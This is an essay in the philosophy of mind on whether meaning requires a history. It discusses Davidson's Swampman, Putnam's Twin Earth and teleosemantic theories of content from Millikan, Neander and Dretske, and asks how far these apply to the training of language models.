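# Swampman, brains in vats and whether meaning requires a history

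## What it takes for a state to mean something

Thoughts, sentences, maps and instrument readings are about something other than themselves. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and the weather makes the belief true or false. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau asks how sound waves, marks on paper and neurons, which are ordinary physical arrangements, can stand for anything else. One disputed question is whether what a state means depends on how it came about or only on how it is now.

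Two imaginary cases have shaped the dispute. Swampman, whom Donald Davidson introduced in 1987, is an exact physical copy of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp and so has no past. The brain in a vat, which Hilary Putnam made famous in this debate, has a past, but a computer has fed it every experience and it has never touched the things it seems to talk about. Language models now raise the question in practice, because they have a long past that consists almost entirely of text.

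### A gauge that sticks

A car's fuel gauge is a simple example of something with a meaning. When the needle stands at the half mark, it represents the tank as half full. The needle's position is the *vehicle*, the physical or numerical state that carries a meaning. The *content* is what the state is about or represents as being so, in this case that the tank is half full. A digital display showing 50% would have the same content but a different vehicle. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan (2018) says that a state has content when there is a condition under which it represents accurately. She adds that a representation has effects only through its vehicle.

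Now suppose the fuel gauge's needle jams at the half mark and the driver covers another 300 kilometres, leaving the tank almost dry. This is *misrepresentation*, because the needle's position has a content that does not fit the facts. The position must still mean "half full" for there to be any mistake. If jamming had removed its meaning, the gauge would be broken but would not misrepresent the fuel level.

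The same thing happens where no engineer is involved. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region, whose firing represents the rat's location. If they misfire, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. Whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat is, but the rat's location seems to make no difference to how one cell drives the next.

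One obvious theory, that a state means whatever it correlates with, has two problems. The first is that it leaves no room for error. Smoke correlates with fire, and the rings in a trunk with the age of the tree, but Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, distinguishes this "natural meaning" from representation, which can be wrong. The needle of a fuel gauge stands at half when the tank is half full or when the mechanism jams. If the needle means whatever brings it to that position, it means "half full or jammed", which is true even when the mechanism has jammed, so the gauge is never mistaken. Shea calls this the disjunction problem. The second problem is that the needle correlates more closely with the electric current that moves it than with the fuel, which affects the current through a float. If meaning depended on the strength of the correlation, the needle would represent the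 current instead of the fuel.

A faulty gauge's reading still means something because the gauge has a function. The philosopher Feser (2010) illustrates this with Fred Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell. People still take its ring to mean that somebody pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that.

### Meaning with and without an interpreter

The half mark on a fuel gauge is about fuel rather than electric current only because people built the gauge to show fuel and drivers use it that way, so its meaning is interpreter-given. Words are plausibly like this too. On the account Shea sketches, "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats.

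That account cannot cover the thoughts themselves. If a thought had content only because someone interpreted it, the interpreter's own thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on without end. So at least some states must have content whether or not anyone interprets them. Some philosophers call such meaning intrinsic, which can mislead, since meaning that needs no interpreter may still depend on surroundings or on the past. Shea's word, "underived", avoids the confusion. According to Feser, Dretske suggested that nature gives things functions, as engineers do, and that these natural functions might ground meaning that nobody assigned.

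Some philosophers reject so sharp a line. On Daniel Dennett's view, which Shea regards as a serious rival to his own, to have beliefs is to behave in patterns that others can predict by treating you as a believer. If you arrange to meet a colleague at a café in Canberra at ten one morning three months from now, you can predict where the colleague will be at that time. No one could do this in practice by tracking the colleague's physics. The view is less subjective than it sounds, because the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Egan accepts that the vehicles are real inner states but treats content as partly a gloss that the scientist adds. A researcher describes the content as "cat" rather than "cat-shaped pattern on the retina" because "cat" helps to explain how the animal gets around.

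Both views seem to make history less important. If being interpretable now is enough for having beliefs, it is hard to see why an odd origin should matter.

### Twin Earth

The case that persuaded many philosophers to look outside the thinker for what determines meaning comes from *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth almost exactly, down to people who speak English, except for the liquid in its lakes and taps. People there call it "water", it tastes like water and it quenches thirst, but it has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ.

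Putnam then moves the example back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth. They are duplicates in appearance, feelings and interior monologue, and both use the word "water." Even so, Putnam argues, Oscar1's word refers to H2O and Oscar2's refers to XYZ. If Oscar1 had called a glass of XYZ "water," he would have been wrong, though nobody alive could have corrected him. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head," because what is going on inside the two men is the same and so cannot settle what their word refers to.

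The argument depends mostly on the claim that in 1750 "water" already referred to only one of the two liquids, rather than covering both until chemistry narrowed it. Putnam defends this claim by appealing to how people teach such words. A speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that he and his community have called by that name. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, and a whole community can be wrong about it for a long time. On this account, the word's meaning did not change after 1750, but people's knowledge of the liquid improved.

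Some critics do not share the intuition. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might simply be a kind of water. Gabriel Segal pointed out that people reasoned with the concept of phlogiston even though no such substance existed, which suggests that the kind of content that explains reasoning may not depend on what exists in the world. The story also has a flaw, since human bodies are largely water and the two Oscars could not be duplicates. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each was the same, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. A double on a planet where the two words were swapped would mean beeches by it.

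Putnam was writing about words, but Colin McGinn and others applied his argument to thoughts. They argued that if Oscar1's sentence "water quenches thirst" expresses a belief about H2O, his double's belief is about something else. Tyler Burge then extended the argument to social surroundings. In his example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false, because arthritis affects only joints. If the same man, with the same inner states, had grown up in a community that uses "arthritis" for thigh ailments too, then on Burge's view he would have a different belief, which may well be true.

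An *intrinsic duplicate* of a thing is exactly like it in present internal makeup, whatever its past or surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a penny, whose exact duplicate must share its shape but need not be in the same pocket. *Externalism* is the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker, so intrinsic duplicates can differ in what they think. The same encyclopedia's *Externalism About Mental Content* compares this to a mosquito bite. A surgeon could make an indistinguishable mark on the skin, but it would not be a mosquito bite without a mosquito. *Internalism* is the view that the thinker's present internal state fixes content, or at least an important kind of it. Many philosophers accept Putnam's verdict and hold that the Oscars also share a second, "narrow" content.

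### Three things outside the head

Whether a bump is a mosquito bite depends on its past. Putnam's Twin Earth story is less clear about whether content does too, because it varies several things together. XYZ surrounds Oscar2 now, but he has also spent his life drinking it and hearing people talk about it, and his ancestors evolved in a world full of it. An externalist might ground content in any of these facts, and whether history matters depends on which they choose.

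If Oscar1 were flown to Twin Earth while he slept, his present surroundings would differ from those he had past contact with. He would wake among lakes of XYZ, having learned the word "water" only from H2O. If present surroundings fix content, his word would have changed its meaning overnight. If past causal contact fixes it, he would be wrong to point at a lake and call it water. Putnam's account of pointing supports the second answer, since it relies on what speakers have called water on other occasions.

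Selection, unlike causal contact, requires a process that kept a trait because of what the trait did. Suppose a chick hatches in an incubator and ducks at the first hawk-shaped shadow it sees, because ancestors that ducked tended to survive. The chick has had no contact with hawks, but its ducking has a history of selection. A lightning scar on an oak comes from causal contact with lightning, but no process preserved the scar for any use it had.

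Egan describes two ways for a causal theory to allow a "cat" state to misfire at a large rat on a dark night. Dretske requires that only cats set the state off during a learning period. Jerry Fodor requires that rats trigger the state only because cats do, and not the other way round. Fodor's condition concerns how the causal links relate to one another and involves no learning period, so a philosopher can be an externalist and still deny that meaning requires a history.

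The latest figures on philosophers' views come from a 2020 poll with 1,785 respondents, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Of the 1,514 who answered the question about mental content, 58.1% accepted or leaned towards externalism and 26.4% internalism, including those who endorsed more than one answer. Counting single answers only, the figures are 53.8% and 21.9%, and the remaining 24.2% combined the options or chose something else. A 2009 poll found 51.1% for externalism, but PhilPapers warns against comparing the two results because the populations differ.

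A more specific question, about what grounds the "aboutness" of mental states, drew 717 answers. Causal or teleological accounts were the most popular, at 34.7%, ahead of interpretational accounts like Dennett's, at 15.1%. The causal or teleological option includes theories that appeal to past causal contact or to selection, but also causal theories that don't require a past, so the poll doesn't measure how many philosophers think meaning requires a history.

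### How a language model comes about

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next *token* in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The program turns each token in the text into a list of numbers and puts the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The *weights* are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and then stay the same from one text to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate results for one particular text. Activations are the closest thing in a language model to firing patterns in a brain, which makes them natural candidates for vehicles of content but doesn't settle whether they carry any.

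Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts. The usual one is the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token | previous tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens the model has to predict, and p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), which uses the same average, calls next-token prediction the fundamental training objective of modern language models. If the model gave "empty" a probability of 0.9 in "the tank is nearly empty", that token adds about 0.11 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this quantity as the "surprise" of the prediction. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so it would be the same if the writer was wrong about the fuel.

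The training program then changes the weights to reduce the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L

θ stands for all the weights together. ∇L, the gradient, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.300 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.001 becomes 0.298. Every weight moves at once, the program takes another batch of text, and the cycle repeats a very large number of times. (Developers mostly use refinements of this rule that rescale the gradient.) When training stops, the text has left its mark on the model only through the values the weights ended up with.

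Training has two phases. *Pre-training* starts from random weights and runs on very large collections of text. It produces a base model that, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is generally not yet fit for practical use. *Post-training* then trains the model on instructions, human preferences or success at tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a standard version, which begins with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts paired with good responses, using the same kind of loss as pre-training. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores each one 1 or 0, and gradient steps raise the average score.

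Developers may also tune a model towards responses that are scored more highly by people, or by a smaller model that imitates human taste. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip this step where a program can check the answers. It also notes that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. In one case it describes, a few hundred worked examples were enough to get some attempts passing and others failing, which gave reinforcement learning a difference to reinforce.

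A process that produces variation and then favours what succeeded sounds a lot like selection, while pre-training, which adjusts weights to fit existing text, sounds less like it. The comparison matters only if a state needs a past to mean anything. If it does, we then have to ask whether training counts as that kind of past.

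## Davidson's Swampman and the intuitions it tests

Donald Davidson told the story of Swampman in "Knowing One's Own Mind", his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in Los Angeles on 28 March 1986. The address appeared in print in 1987, and Davidson (2001) reprinted it in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* with later essays that set out more of the theory behind it.

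In the story, Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into his physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica walks out of the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It seems to recognise his friends and return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, one of Davidson's own subjects.

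Davidson thinks the replica still differs from him. It cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and it cannot mean what he means by "house", because it never learned the word. He adds that he does not see how it can mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts. He qualifies this in a footnote, where he says that things that come about by accident or artifice can think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right kind of causal history. He also credits Stephen Stich there with a very similar example.

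### What the story was for

The address is mainly about self-knowledge. People usually know what they think without consulting evidence, but they need evidence to know what anyone else thinks. Davidson calls this first person authority. People can still be wrong about their own minds, but someone who sincerely reports a belief normally has it.

Externalism seems to threaten our knowledge of our own thoughts. If Oscar1's belief about the glass in front of him depends on the chemistry of the stuff he learned the word "water" from, and he knows no chemistry, then apparently he doesn't know which belief he has. Davidson describes the result as Cartesian scepticism in reverse, since we would be mostly right about the world but could easily be wrong about our own thoughts.

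Davidson traces the threat to the assumption that a thought can't be wholly in the head if we identify it by its relation to something outside. His counterexample is sunburn, which has to be caused by the sun but is still a condition of the skin. Likewise, he thinks, a belief can be a state of the brain even though its history makes it a belief about water.

A remaining difficulty is that a doctor who could examine only the skin couldn't tell whether the sun had burned it, and a thinker may seem to be in the same position with her own mind. Davidson replies that having a thought doesn't involve inspecting an inner object. A speaker doesn't need to check whether she generally applies "water" to the right stuff. Whatever she regularly applies the word to gives it its meaning, so she can be wrong about a particular glass but not about most of them.

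Swampman plays little part in Davidson's argument for externalism, which he says needs no thought experiments. He offers it to readers who may be tired of Twin Earth, and later remarks that it shows "more directly" than Putnam's and Burge's cases that physically similar people can differ in what they think. In a later reply to critics, quoted in Borgoni and Souza's *Davidson's Externalisms* (2009), he regretted "these sorties into science fiction".

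The story also fits awkwardly with Davidson's solution, which reassures only creatures that already have thoughts. If Swampman has none, it will still say, as confidently as anyone, that it knows what it means by "house".

Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, attacks the comparison with sunburn. He argues that three claims cannot all be true: the two brains are alike, the two minds differ, and mental events are brain events. But he treats the last claim as equivalent to a stronger one, that the present state of the brain settles what a person thinks. Davidson's description of Swampman contradicts the stronger claim but is compatible with the weaker one, because two brain events could be alike in themselves and still have different histories, as two burns can.

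### From "house" to no thoughts at all

Davidson gives his reasons in a few sentences. Spelled out, with the support he offers elsewhere in the address, they come to something like this:

1. Before the lightning struck, the replica did not exist, so it had met nobody and learned no words.
2. Nobody can recognise or remember what they have never come across. So the replica recognises and remembers nothing.
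3. A word gets its meaning from the circumstances in which the speaker learned and used it. So the replica does not mean house by "house".
4. All its other words are in the same position. So it means nothing by any of them.
5. All thought, like all language, rests on connections of this kind. So the replica has no thoughts.

The step about recognition and memory is hard to dispute. Leclerc explains it with an idea from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who called a property "rooted" outside the time at which a thing has it if the thing must also exist at some other time to have it. Being divorced is one example, since it requires an earlier marriage. Remembering your father and recognising a friend are others.

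Leclerc puts knowing the meaning of a word on the same list, following Gilbert Ryle's remark that to know something, in one important sense, is to have learned it and not forgotten it. This is more contestable, because if someone woke up able to hold a conversation in Finnish, most people would say that she knew Finnish and wonder how she came to know it.

Even if Swampman cannot recognise anyone, that would not show that it has no thoughts. "Recognise" is a success word, like "see", and a state can fall short of recognition and still have content. A man who greets a stranger as an old friend has not recognised anyone, but he has a false belief about who is in front of him. Likewise, if Swampman greets Davidson's friends with false memories of dinners it never attended, it has many thoughts, most of them false. Davidson needs a separate reason to say that it has no memories at all, true or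 false.

The step about "house" also combines two claims, that Swampman can't mean what Davidson means by the word and that it means nothing by it. Twin Earth supports the view that speakers with different histories can mean different things by the same word. But both Oscars have a history, so the case doesn't show whether a speaker without one can mean anything. Even if Swampman can't mean what Davidson means, its word might still mean something.

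Davidson's main support for the last step is his account of how words connect with things. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". People can learn the word without ever seeing the moon, but he holds that language and thought as a whole must rest on such direct connections. He also holds that nobody can believe there is a cat in the room without many other beliefs about animals and physical objects. This would explain why Swampman couldn't have even a few thoughts that seem to need no contact with anything, such as thoughts about arithmetic. But Swampman's states are related to one another just as Davidson's are, so the interdependence of beliefs is a reason to deny that Swampman has thoughts only if we already assume that thought requires a history.

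### Two creatures and a table

In later essays Davidson asks what makes something a response to one thing rather than another. The same problem arose with the fuel gauge, whose needle follows the electric current more closely than the fuel. A child learns to say "table" when a table is in view, but the child responds more reliably to patterns of light at its eyes. Why, then, is the word about tables rather than about those patterns?

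In "The Second Person", Davidson answers that it takes a second creature to settle what the child is responding to. The child finds tables similar to one another, and so does its teacher, who also finds the child's utterances of "table" similar. If we trace the causes of their responses back from each of them, the two lines meet at the table, even though different light reaches their eyes. Davidson calls this arrangement *triangulation*. He says the second creature is needed for there to be an answer at all, not to help us find it.

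Triangulation also allows for mistakes. In "The Emergence of Thought", two creatures come to expect certain things in their surroundings when they see each other react, and sometimes the expectation fails. Davidson thinks the idea of being wrong comes from such failures. He doesn't think triangulation is enough for thought, though. Some monkeys give different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond appropriately, yet he doesn't think they have beliefs. He thinks thought also needs language, which lets each party know that the other has the same object in mind. He even denies that a Robinson Crusoe who had never communicated with anyone could speak a language.

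When Swampman forms, it has never been part of such a triangle. Ten minutes later it may be standing in the rain with one of Davidson's friends, each responding to the rain and to the other. If a present exchange is enough for thought, Swampman has thoughts by then. But Davidson requires more. In a passage that Borgoni and Souza quote, he says that the history of past perceiving necessarily fixes the content of our simplest beliefs.

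The view that meaning requires past responses has some support, since a response can be similar to others only if there are others. But a pattern of responses can also exist as a disposition. Since the lightning struck, Swampman has been disposed to say "rain" whenever it rains. Davidson's triangulation argument gives a reason to think that a creature needs to interact with other creatures for its states to be about anything definite, but it is less clear why that interaction has to be in the past.

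### What people are reacting to

Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. But the conviction that it has a mind can combine several judgements, and accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the rest.

One judgement is that Swampman is conscious and can, for example, have a headache. Davidson's premises about learning words don't show that it feels no pain. Leclerc agrees that Swampman lacks Davidson's beliefs but still thinks it has sensations and experiences. A reader who vividly imagines the headache and concludes that Davidson is wrong may have shown only that Swampman feels something.

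Intuitively, Swampman also behaves intelligently. Davidson grants that it moves exactly as he would have, although Leclerc doubts that this is possible. Leclerc argues that speaking creatively involves judging that a new situation resembles earlier ones in which a word applied, and that Swampman has no earlier situations to compare. But Swampman has exactly the same kind of brain processes that let Davidson extend a word to a new case, so it would behave as he would have. The dispute is over whether those processes count as judgements.

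Davidson's argument is about whether Swampman has beliefs and desires, and here the intuition against Davidson does have some force. We would ordinarily explain why Swampman walks to the house by saying that it wants to get dry and thinks the house is that way. Leclerc asks what is left of that explanation if Swampman only seems to have these attitudes. We could instead cite neurons and muscles, but that would leave out something that Davidson and Swampman appear to have in common.

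The last judgement is that Swampman is thinking about particular people. It says it is looking forward to seeing Putnam, but its only link to him is its resemblance to someone who knew him. Someone could hold that Swampman believes it is raining and that houses keep rain out, but deny that it has yet had a thought about Putnam.

### Whether the replica would pass for Davidson

Read and Allesøe, in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, argue that the story breaks down earlier. The tree is in a different part of the swamp from Davidson. If the replica's brain matches his exactly, then everything it registers about its location and posture is wrong, because it describes Davidson's. They predict that the replica would be radically confused, perhaps permanently insane, and would not calmly walk home. They also object to its appearing all at once, because experience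 takes time and a creature that comes into existence in an instant at first has no present to live in.

They consider the case of a man whom the lightning knocks unconscious and throws a few metres. He would wake up disoriented and soon recover. They reply that Swampman's case is worse because it appears in the new place without having moved there. But it is hard to see how this difference could affect what happens next. Swampman's eyes take in its new surroundings immediately, just as the man's do, and if their brains start out alike, they should recover alike. An exact physical copy would include the blood flow and electrical activity under way in Davidson's brain, so Swampman's brain would not start out static.

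The story is also easy to repair by having the replica form exactly where Davidson was standing, an instant after his body has gone. Read and Allesøe consider this version, but they add that the replica would also need Davidson's past, which would simply make it Davidson. This second change isn't needed, because the new location alone removes the mismatch, and the replica still forms by chance.

Even if Read and Allesøe are right that Swampman would be confused, this doesn't help Davidson. A creature startled to find no tree on its left expected one there. That expectation misrepresents its surroundings, and misrepresentation requires content. They also say that Swampman might have no thoughts at all, but then it would have nothing to be confused about.

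### What an interpreter would find

A more damaging objection comes from Davidson's own philosophy. *Radical interpretation* is his name for working out from scratch what a speaker of an unknown language means. The interpreter notes which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. She also assumes that the speaker is right most of the time, an assumption Davidson calls the principle of charity. From this she builds a theory of the conditions under which each sentence is true. If the speaker agrees to "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and not otherwise, she will conclude that the sentence is true when it is raining.

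Davidson thinks such an interpreter could discover everything there is to meaning. As Borgoni and Souza put it, he holds that minds exist to the extent that interpreters can attribute them. An interpreter who met Swampman would easily understand it as an English speaker with mostly true beliefs and an interest in philosophy. Swampman therefore has a mind on this view, which conflicts with Davidson's other view.

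Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig raised this problem in 2005. According to Read and Allesøe, they distinguish two kinds of externalism. On the first, which fits radical interpretation, content depends only on present surroundings and dispositions. On the second, which fits Swampman, content depends on past interactions. Lepore and Ludwig conclude that Davidson should give up Swampman. Goldberg argues in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) that they underestimate the conflict, because the story sets two incompatible accounts of meaning against each other. Both accounts tie what words mean to how suitable subjects respond to them.

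Davidson could reply that interpretation takes time too. The interpreter must hear Swampman say "house" on several occasions and see what prompts it. By the time she has enough evidence, houses have prompted Swampman's use of the word, so it has the beginnings of a history. The two views would then differ only about the first few hours or days. But the reply works only for an interpreter who has to wait and watch. Davidson says that dispositions are real features of brains and muscles, and an interpreter who knew all of Swampman's dispositions could interpret it as soon as it formed. To reject her interpretation, Davidson would have to require a past for some reason unrelated to interpretation, and Lepore and Ludwig doubt that he can do this while keeping interpretation basic.

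### When Swampman's words acquire meaning

Jackman, in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, tries to keep both Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth and the ordinary verdict that Swampman thinks. He argues that intuitions about different cases can't contradict each other, and that a conflict arises only if a single factor has to fix meaning in every case. He proposes that interpreters should weigh several factors, with past applications of a word counting for more than present dispositions or future use.

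This gives the usual result on Twin Earth. Oscar1 is disposed to call both H2O and XYZ "water", but he has applied the word only to H2O and believes that water is a single natural kind, so his word refers only to H2O. Dispositions matter when past use fits more than one interpretation. Suppose that everything magenta on Earth has a certain surface texture, and that magenta things on another planet have a different one. A traveller from Earth who calls those things "magenta" seems to be right, although past use of the word fits the texture as well as the colour.

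Swampman has no past use of words to outweigh its dispositions. It is disposed to call water "water" and will go on doing so, and Jackman concludes from this that Swampman means water by the word from the start. He points out that interpreters always find out what someone meant by a word partly by seeing how they use it afterwards. He would therefore immediately grant Swampman the content that Davidson thinks it must take time to acquire.

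Davidson could object that later use is normally evidence of what a word already meant, not the source of that meaning. Swampman might say "water" at nine in the morning and be flown at noon to Twin Earth, where it spends the rest of its life talking about XYZ. If future use fixes meaning, what Swampman meant at nine depends on whether the flight happens. Jackman would answer that the past, too, matters only because of its role in interpretation, and that the future can take over that role when there is no past, but it would still be odd for the nine o'clock meaning to depend on the flight.

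His case seems stronger for dispositions, and another of his examples depends on them. He imagines a second Swampman that forms on an uninhabited planet 20,000 years ago and will never encounter a house or a toaster. He thinks it might still have thoughts about both, because what makes something a toaster is what it does rather than what it is made of. It couldn't think about Memphis, and its use of "Berkeley" would be like our ancestors' use of "Prometheus", a name that refers to nobody. Future use can't explain its thoughts about toasters, since there won't be any toasters to talk about, so if it has these thoughts, it has them because of how it is now.

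Davidson and Jackman at least agree that Swampman will have thoughts before long. Philosophers who ground content in a history of selection may deny even this, because Swampman has no ancestors and cannot gain any by meeting people and learning new words. Jackman names Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), among these philosophers.

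## How a history of selection could fix what a state represents

Theories that ground content in selection grew out of the failure of a simpler idea, that a state represents whatever causes it. That idea is attractive because causes are part of the ordinary physical world and need no interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the plainest version the crude causal theory. On this theory, an inner state represents cows if and only if cows always cause it.

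### A horse on a dark night

Suppose someone looks over a gate on a dark night, sees a horse and thinks "cow". On the crude theory, her thought means "cow, or horse in the dark", so she has made no mistake. The jammed fuel gauge was an earlier example of this difficulty, which Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem.

Trouble can also arise without a mistake. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that musing about horses might lead someone to muse about cows. No cow has caused the thought, yet the thinker has made no error.

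A further difficulty, the distance problem, arises even in broad daylight. The crude theory does not determine whether a state represents the cow, the light the cow reflects or the image on the retina, just as it did not determine whether the gauge represented the fuel or the current in the gauge. But if people represented only the light, it would make little sense for someone who sees a chair across the room to walk over and sit on it.

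In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise both problems for neural networks, where a correlation between activations and a feature of the world doesn't settle what the activations represent.

One possible repair is to count only causes that operate in favourable conditions. In good light and at close range, perhaps only cows make someone think "cow". But it is hard to say which conditions are favourable without already knowing what the thought is about. Daylight, for example, is good for seeing cows but not stars.

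Fodor's own proposal, that horses trigger the thought of a cow only because cows do, doesn't rely on favourable conditions. Boghossian notes that it seems to bring back the distance problem, because cows trigger the thought only through sights, sounds and smells. Fodor replied that almost any sight or smell could make a suitably informed person think of cows, so there is no fixed list of them for the thought to be about instead.

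### What hearts are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump. On the selected-effects account, this is because hearts exist today as a result of pumping, which helped their past owners survive and reproduce, while the noise did not help. A trait's *selected-effects function* is the past effect that explains why the trait persists.

The philosopher Karen Neander gave a more exact definition in 1991. A trait's function is to do what earlier traits of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors, or relatives who shared their genes, to reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the trait. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

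This is the main reason philosophers of content like the account. On a rival view, associated with Robert Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the working of the whole system. A gland that can no longer secrete its hormone no longer makes that contribution, so it is hard to say that the gland is failing at anything. Some defenders of the rival view reply that a malfunction is just a statistically unusual condition. But Papineau points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, even though fertilising eggs is what sperm are for.

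When defenders of selected effects say that a gland fails, they mean that it does not do what explains why such glands exist, and they are not claiming that it ought to. A trait can also lose its function. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs that selection favoured for flight, but flippers are not for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection when assigning functions.

Processes other than natural selection over many generations might also give things functions. Learning keeps responses that brought rewards, and Justin Garson argues that competition within the brain, which preserves some neural connections and not others, counts as selection too. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the same claim about the training of language models.

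*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) adds *derived* functions, which items get from the devices that produce them. If an octopus's skin shows a pattern that no octopus has shown before, the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus on that patch of seabed, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to its surroundings. Swampman would have none of these kinds of function when it forms.

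### From a function to a content

To get from functions to content, take a signal that guides behaviour. Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. Papineau's account of such cases can be set out in four steps:

1. Whatever receives the signal has a function. Here, the listening monkeys' response is for avoiding predators.
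2. The receiver responds to the signal with some behaviour, in this case looking up.
3. There is a condition under which that behaviour will achieve the receiver's end, namely an eagle overhead.
4. The signal represents that condition.

Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that passing clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the monkeys' eagle calls. The call could be worth having even if nine in ten were false alarms, because a needless glance takes only a moment and a missed eagle can be fatal. But only the calls made when an eagle was about helped the monkeys survive, and that is why monkeys still give and heed the call. So the call means "eagle". A call set off by a cloud is a misrepresentation because it fails to do what the signal is for.

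On this account, a signal is true when it performs its function, and critics object that falsehoods can be useful too. Boghossian, following Fodor, complains that selection might favour mechanisms that hide the truth. Papineau's example is the inflated opinion that most people seem to have of their own social standing. Perhaps its purpose is to make them enterprising, in which case the belief serves that purpose when it is false.

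He replies that a trait can have more than one function. Large earlobes, for example, may help with both hearing and temperature control. Beliefs also have the function of guiding people towards whatever they want, which requires the beliefs to be true. Someone who overrates her popularity, and so enters a popularity contest to win $100, will not get the money. For this reply to work, there must be a reason why the guiding function fixes the content, rather than the confidence-boosting one. A good reason is that beliefs guide action whatever they are about, while only a few boost anyone's confidence.

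### What the frog's signal represents

Philosophers have tested these ideas mostly on the frog. A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, which in its natural surroundings is usually a fly. When the frog sees such a thing, a signal in its visual system triggers the snap, and the question is what that signal represents.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on what its user needed to be true. In the frog, the user is the set of motor mechanisms that aim and launch the tongue to get food. Snapping helped to preserve such mechanisms on the occasions when it fed frogs, and it could feed them only if there was food where they snapped. The signal therefore means "frog food there, now". This deals with the distance problem, because frogs can't feed on light or retinal images. It also doesn't matter how often specks of dirt set off the signal, provided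 that food was there often enough for frogs to benefit.

Millikan adds that signals come in systems. In a honeybee's waggle dance, the length and direction of the run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. Bees that followed dances found food because a rule connected the run to the nectar's location. The rule gives each possible dance a content, including a dance for a distance that no bee has signaled before.

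But frogs needed more than food. They also needed oxygen and gravity, and the signal presumably doesn't mean "food, with enough oxygen". Defenders of Millikan answer that oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs, so it isn't specific to the signal. Neander's objection is harder to meet. A fly benefits a frog only if it carries no dangerous infection and no crow is waiting to eat the frog, so the signal's content might have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system receives no information about infections or crows, so it cannot have the function of producing signals that match such complicated conditions. This reply makes the content depend on what the visual system can detect as well as on what the tongue mechanisms need.

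On Neander's theory, what a signal represents depends on what its producer was selected to respond to. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. Frogs' visual systems spread because small, dark, moving things caused them to produce the signal. They have never been causally sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing there". The response spread because such things were often nutritious, but on her view their being nutritious is not part of the content.

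The same visual systems were also selected for responding to the light that bounced off those things, which brings back the distance problem. Neander answers that frogs were selected for responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. So the state represents the object rather than the light.

On Neander's theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a dark pellet has made no mistake about what it sees. Papineau thinks this conclusion comes from assuming that traits in healthy animals can't malfunction merely because the surroundings are unhelpful. An insect's camouflage, for instance, can fail to hide it on the wrong leaf even though nothing is wrong with the insect. Neander could agree that the snapping has failed but deny that the seeing has. Her theory still allows for error, because a frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in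 the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

On Fred Dretske's theory, what a state represents depends on what it was recruited to indicate. In his strict sense, a state *indicates* something when, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of that thing is one. A state cannot indicate a fly when there is no fly, so indication alone does not allow for error. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it.

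In the version of the theory that Stich summarises, a state gets its function through learning. Suppose a pigeon has an inner state that indicates a red light, and pecking is rewarded only when the light is red. Reward links the state to pecking because the state indicates red, and indicating red becomes the state's function. If an orange light later sets off the state, the pigeon misrepresents the light.

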